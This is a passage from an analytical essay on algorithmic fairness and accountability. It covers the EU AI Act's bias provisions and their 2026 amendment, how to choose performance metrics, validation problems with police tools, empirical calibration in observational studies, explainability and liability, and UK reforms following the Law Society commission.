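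Olhede and Wolfe go further and write that no correction is possible without the sensitive information. That is too strong as a general rule. An employer can drop a font from its model because fonts are irrelevant to the job, without knowing anybody's sex. Olhede and Wolfe also cite a 2017 paper by Michael Veale and Reuben Binns on mitigating discrimination without collecting sensitive data. But the employer cannot find out whether such measures have worked without the information or some substitute for it.

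People have good reasons not to hand the information over. An employer that asks applicants about their ethnicity to check for discrimination could use their answers to discriminate, or a thief could steal them. The law can reduce this danger by letting the employer use the answers to check its algorithm but not to decide about an applicant, though applicants may find it hard to verify that the employer complies.

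The European Union has tried to deal with both problems in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its article on data covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and lending. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers (the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed) to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, which addresses selective recording. Providers must also consider what their data is supposed to measure, which is the right question about arrests, and pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future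 inputs, as with the police patrols. The article does not name a measure of fairness, so it does not tell providers how to resolve Chouldechova's conflict.

The fifth paragraph of Article 10 originally permitted the use of sensitive data for this work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph in July 2026 and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The permission covers "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit its re-use, control and document access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. They must also record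 why they needed it. The new article extends the permission, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

Lawmakers disagreed about how strictly to limit the use of sensitive data to correct bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but listed this use of data among their main concerns, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The provisional deal on the amendments restored the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

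The safeguards address much of the privacy objection, but they make bias harder to detect. Keeping the data from other parties protects applicants, but it would seem to prevent an outside auditor from recalculating error rates by ethnicity. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias will have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned.

As of December 2026, the permission is in force but the duty is not. The European Union postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duty will not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU delayed the duty partly because the technical standards were late. The European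 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then and the rest were still in development.

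## Measuring performance and holding someone accountable

Standards for high-risk systems have to specify what a system must do well, because in general no single design is best by every metric. Olhede and Wolfe call the metric for "performing well" the most crucial choice in designing an algorithm. A designer may want the best average result, so that most users have a good outcome, or may want to limit the worst results, even if the average gets somewhat worse. Computing time can matter too, since an ambulance can't use a perfect route that takes too long to compute.

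Suppose a welfare office is choosing between three algorithms that calculate how much to pay each claimant. It tests them on 100 past claims whose correct amounts it knows, and for each algorithm it ranks the claims by the size of the error. These invented figures are in pounds a month.

| Error per claim | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 claims with the smallest errors | 10 | 5 | 20 |
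| Next 40 claims | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Worst 10 claims | 50 | 135 | 30 |
| Average of all 100 | 20 | 20 | 23 |

A and B have the same average error, but B is more accurate for most claimants and gets one claim in ten wrong by £135, which may be a large part of somebody's rent. If the office looks at the median claim, it will choose B. If it squares the errors before averaging them, as analysts often do to penalise large ones, C does slightly better than A and much better than B. Olhede and Wolfe suggest that the public might want to compare the effects of the worst 10 per cent of erroneous decisions with those of the best 10 per cent of correct ones. To do that, the office would have to find out what happens to people it underpays, which the figures in the table don't measure.

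The Law Society commission on which Olhede sat concluded that criminal justice bodies should never outsource such choices. Its report, with Veale as lead author, notes that officials often make the same trade-offs implicitly when they don't use algorithms, and that using machine learning rigorously forces them to be more explicit. But a contractor can easily hide the choice. If the welfare office is told only that the average error is £20, nobody there will know that the office has accepted errors of £135.

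### Unusual people and changing conditions

A good result in a large test is also weak evidence of how well a tool works for unusual people. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of 10,000 test cases. The standard error of that figure is only about 0.2 percentage points, but perhaps just three of the 10,000 people resemble a particular applicant. Even if the tool was right about all three, its error rate for such people could be as high as 63 per cent, because a tool with that error rate would still get three in a row right about one time in twenty. This is one reason why, as Olhede and Wolfe argue, nobody can guarantee much about predictions for people far from the bulk of the data. They add that cleaning the data, which almost every algorithm requires, may lead to unfair decisions about people outside the mainstream. For example, an analyst who deletes wildly varying incomes as recording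 errors may be removing seasonal workers from the data.

Validation also goes out of date. Olhede and Wolfe give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. They attribute its limitations to a poor understanding of how the phenomenon changes over time. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) faced a similar risk. The force developed it in 2015–16 from 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, so its newest cases were about three years old. The police used HART to identify people at moderate risk of reoffending, whom they could offer a four-month programme instead of prosecution. If the programme works, some people whom HART correctly rated as moderate risk will not reoffend, and its forecasts will seem less accurate than they were. To check the tool properly, the force would need to know what happens to similar people who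 are not in the programme.

Performance can also differ from one place to the next. When South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a Champions League football event, the software produced 2,632 matches, of which 3 per cent were correct. After the force raised the threshold for a match, 61 per cent of 18 matches were correct at a small Elvis festival, and 9 per cent of 60 were correct at a large boxing match. The festival figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 matches (the 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 83 per cent), but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two events. None of these percentages measures how many wanted people walked past the cameras unrecognised.

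In *AI is Statistics* (2026), the Royal Statistical Society makes a similar complaint about more recent claims for live facial recognition, which sometimes come without confidence intervals, details of sampling or results for different demographic groups. The society wants anyone who uses AI for high-stakes decisions to check whether the system's inputs still resemble its training data, and to show how well it performs when they do not. It considers it inadequate to check a system only once, before deployment.

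A single score can also hide inconsistency. Suppose someone asks an AI model the same 100 questions five times, with slightly different wording each time, and it gets 95 right in every round. If it misses the same five questions each time, it answers the other 95 reliably, but if it misses five new ones each time, it answers only 75 reliably. An employer using the second kind of model might reject an applicant it would have accepted if she had worded her CV slightly differently.

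### Quantifying uncertainty

Olhede and Wolfe connect this kind of arbitrariness with reproducibility in science. They argue that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a decision is fair if it is based on a result that researchers cannot reproduce. They discuss this in relation to medical studies that use existing health records, the subject of one paper from their Royal Society meeting.

*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that arose with the faulty blood-pressure monitors. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval allows for random error but not for systematic error. If doctors prescribe one antidepressant mainly to older patients, for example, that drug may appear to cause strokes.

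Schuemie and colleagues' remedy is to try the whole analysis on questions whose answers are known. They chose 52 "negative controls", outcomes they believed no depression treatment causes, such as ingrown nails. If the rate of ingrown nails differs between two treatments by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from a flaw in the data or the analysis. They then added simulated cases to the controls to create outcomes with a known effect, and measured how far their estimates were from the true effects. They compare the procedure to calibrating a scale with objects of known weight.

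The simplest version calibrates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022) describes how analysts use the negative controls to estimate what results look like when there is no effect. In its usual form, the test statistic is

z = (estimate − m) / √(s² + t²),

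where s is the ordinary standard error, m is the average systematic error on the negative controls, and t is how much that error varies from one control to another. Suppose a study finds that a drug raises the risk of stroke by about 20 per cent, which is 0.18 on the logarithmic scale that analysts use, with s = 0.08. Without calibration, z is 2.25 and the p-value is 0.02, which most journals would count as evidence of harm. If the controls show that m is 0.05 and t is 0.10, z falls to about 1.0 and the p-value rises to 0.31.

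Schuemie and colleagues calibrated confidence intervals, which also requires the simulated outcomes because errors may depend on the size of the true effect. They compared 17 depression treatments in four American insurance databases and published all 17,718 estimates so that nobody could select only the striking ones. Calibration raised the share of comparisons with little variation between databases from 58 to 83 per cent.

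The results matched four of five findings from randomised trials. The exception concerned the antidepressant bupropion. In trials, patients taking it had fewer sexual side effects than patients on several other drugs, but in three of the databases they appeared to have more. In the largest, the calibrated interval put their risk of decreased libido at 1.09 to 1.89 times that of patients on sertraline. Schuemie and colleagues suspect that the patients differed in ways the records did not capture. Guidelines recommend bupropion for people who have had sexual side effects on other drugs, so many patients may have had the problem before they started taking it. The method works only if the controls are subject to the same kinds of error as the question of interest. A control such as ingrown nails would not reveal this bias, because doctors do not consider ingrown nails when choosing an antidepressant.

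Olhede and Wolfe describe this work but do not propose using it for automated decisions, and they say the field needs much new theory. A lender could not simply copy the approach, because it makes estimates about individuals rather than the average effects of treatments, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### How much to explain

People cannot learn from performance measures why an algorithm decided against them. Olhede and Wolfe think accountability is hard to enforce without transparency, but they warn that a list of an algorithm's steps may provide only "the semblance of transparency". Their example is a statement that somebody trained a ten-layer neural network and assessed it by its mean squared error. Even an expert could learn little from this without the training data. The same is true of very simple algorithms. Without the list of past sales, nobody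 can work out a flat's price from the rule that averaged the prices of the two sold flats closest in size.

Olhede and Wolfe argue that the explanation required should depend on the importance of the decision. For a minor decision, very good average performance may be enough. Someone refused a mortgage or parole will most likely need more. People trust engines and medicines they do not understand, but they expect them to meet standards of safety and performance. This comparison is a good argument for testing, but it does not make explanation unnecessary. A low error rate across all prisoners does not help a prisoner whose score depends on another man's conviction, but if he learns of the mistake, he can have the record corrected.

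The barrister Matthew Lavy told the Law Society commission that requiring every component of decision-making in the justice system to be explainable would rule out most current machine learning. He also feared that people would find explainable systems easier to fool. The commission accepted that gaming was a real risk but thought it was often overstated compared with the risks of secrecy. Ruling out opaque methods would not always reduce accuracy much, since four facts from official records predicted rearrest in California as well as COMPAS did.

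### Who is liable?

An explanation may show that a decision was wrong without showing who is liable for it. Olhede and Wolfe discussed this problem in 2017 in *When algorithms go wrong, who is liable?*, and in 2018 they compared an algorithm to a recipe and data to its ingredients. A dish may taste bad because the recipe is poor or because the ingredients are. In the same way, a sound algorithm may produce bad decisions from bad data, and the analyst who wrote the algorithm may not control the data. If the supply of data is interrupted, somebody must also decide when the results have become too poor to use. Since no design is best by every metric, Olhede and Wolfe also ask which design choices could make a designer liable for negligence, but they do not answer. The designer of algorithm B might be negligent if the office had asked for protection against large errors, but probably not if it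 had asked for the best result for most claimants.

The recipe analogy is less helpful for machine learning, where the data partly determine the algorithm. The hiring algorithm deducted points for serif fonts because of the managers' past decisions, so the fault lies partly in the data and partly in the designer's decision to include fonts. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body whose statement Olhede and Wolfe cite, holds that institutions are responsible for the decisions they make with algorithms. On that principle, the applicant could sue the employer, which would then have to recover the money from its suppliers.

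In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, the legal scholar Chris Reed (2018) argues that existing liability law can handle most cases. He thought it was too early for a general system of AI regulation, and that "masterly inactivity" would be better than rules made in ignorance. If the main aim is to compensate victims, investigators can often analyse a system after something has gone wrong. Reed would require explanations in advance only where AI threatens fundamental rights or where the public needs reassurance that it is safe.

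Olhede and Wolfe reply that it can be hard to find the deciding factor afterwards, because many attributes in large data sets vary together. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan based on a model that uses her postcode and school district, which nearly always go together. An investigator deletes the postcode and refits the model, but it still rejects her because it now relies more on the school district. Deleting the school district instead has the same result. Neither attribute appears to have mattered, although she would have got the loan if both had been deleted. Olhede and Wolfe suggest that such analyses may need technical standards. A standard could, for instance, require investigators to test closely related attributes together.

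This reply does not affect every claim. If the police stop a man because of a false face match, he can prove the mistake with his passport without knowing which feature of his face caused it. In a discrimination claim, it matters much more which factor decided the outcome. Liability is also weaker in lending, because a refused applicant cannot easily prove that she would have repaid. Still, Olhede and Wolfe's position is close to Reed's. They think standards could be a soft alternative if regulation lags behind, and remark that this may resemble his approach. Reed makes an exception for fundamental rights, which would cover much of criminal justice.

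### The Law Society commission and UK law since 2019

The commission examined criminal justice and concluded that individual claims could not be the main means of accountability there. Its central finding was a lack of explicit standards, best practice and openness. Even establishing how widely police forces and prisons used algorithms was hard, and depended on who was willing to give evidence or answer freedom of information requests. Some forces knew little about their own tools. South Wales Police's deputy chief constable had described its facial recognition software, from the Japanese company NEC, as "a sealed box".

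The commission therefore proposed a national register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice. Each entry would describe the system, any audits for discrimination, the procedures for using it, and the data sets used to train and test it. The register would include systems that use no personal data, such as maps predicting where crime will occur, because data protection law may not cover them.

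Another recommendation is that the data sets behind facial recognition must meet a test of strict necessity and keep suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses apart. They must also specify how the data were selected, to avoid "selective sampling of the population". This is very close to Olhede's published arguments about biased samples, but the report does not show which commissioner proposed it.

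The commission doubted that rights to an individual explanation, which lawmakers have developed mainly for commercial uses, would help much in criminal justice. The state has far more power than a suspect, and legal aid was dwindling. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who gave evidence, warned of a "transparency fallacy", the assumption that explanations to individuals can regulate a whole system. The commission still recommended that every system be able to explain each decision, because people need reasons in order to decide whether to go to court. It also wanted outsiders to be able to examine the system as a whole, and proposed secure access for researchers and journalists.

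The UK has since partly adopted some of these ideas. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition had been unlawful. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not disclose details of its training data, which the commission wanted in its register.

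In 2021 the government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithms. It announced in 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard, but did not extend the requirement to police forces. The commission had recommended letting campaign groups bring data protection complaints without the authority of the people affected, but the government decided against this in 2021. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 partly fulfils another of the commission's proposals by defining a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, but it also permits solely automated decisions in more circumstances than before.

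### A common framework and its limits

According to the Royal Statistical Society, the UK still relied heavily in March 2026 on existing regulators applying existing law, which is broadly what Reed had advised. The society wants these regulators to adopt a common statistical framework for evaluating AI, with requirements to quantify uncertainty, report results for subgroups and test how systems respond to changed inputs. It does not ask for a new regulator. It compares the present with the early 1990s, when medical research in Britain outgrew the methods for assessing treatments and the country set up a national programme of health technology assessment.

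Such a framework would fit Olhede and Wolfe's expectation that different sectors will develop different standards. A bank and a parole board could both report their errors for the worst-affected 10 per cent of people, even if the law allowed the bank larger errors. But the society goes too far when it suggests combining measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability into a single score, with statistical tests to supply "objective thresholds". A test can show whether an error rate is above 5 per cent, but not whether 5 per cent is the right limit or how much accuracy is worth giving up for fairness. Somebody has to choose the weights, just as the welfare office has to choose between A, B and C, and a single score would hide that choice.

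Olhede's fellow commissioner Sylvie Delacroix has a more basic objection to relying on numbers. In *Beyond Quantification*, Flynn (2026) interviewed her about a position paper of the same name on AI in professions such as medicine, teaching and law. Delacroix argues that some professional uncertainty is ethical or depends on context, and that no probability can express it. If an AI system can communicate only the measurable kind, the professionals who use it may come to neglect the rest. She imagines a family doctor who notices that a system's answer was dangerous because it omitted key diagnostic tools. The doctor flags the answer and discusses with colleagues how the system should indicate that its answers may be incomplete. Delacroix wants professionals to be able to reshape systems in this way over time.

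A hospital could measure part of her example by counting how often the system omits a test that doctors consider essential. But no count can settle whether a particular frail patient should have the test at all, because that depends on what the patient wants and what the doctor thinks is humane. A figure such as "87 per cent confident" would not reflect those considerations. Unmeasured judgement also has failings. Durham's chief constable, Michael Barton, told the commission that custody officers tended to rate offenders as higher risk than the data might justify, which nobody could have discovered without comparing the officers' judgements with outcomes.

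The objection is therefore strong against a single score but much weaker against Olhede. She and Wolfe treat the choice of metric as a human decision, and they would keep the font out of a hiring decision even if including it improved the predictions. They also want people to be able to challenge an automated decision and have a person intervene. But they say little about how that person should record a doubt that can't be quantified, or how the doubt should change the system. A parole officer who thinks a score misses something important about a prisoner can override it, but the algorithm will still give the same score to the next prisoner like that one.
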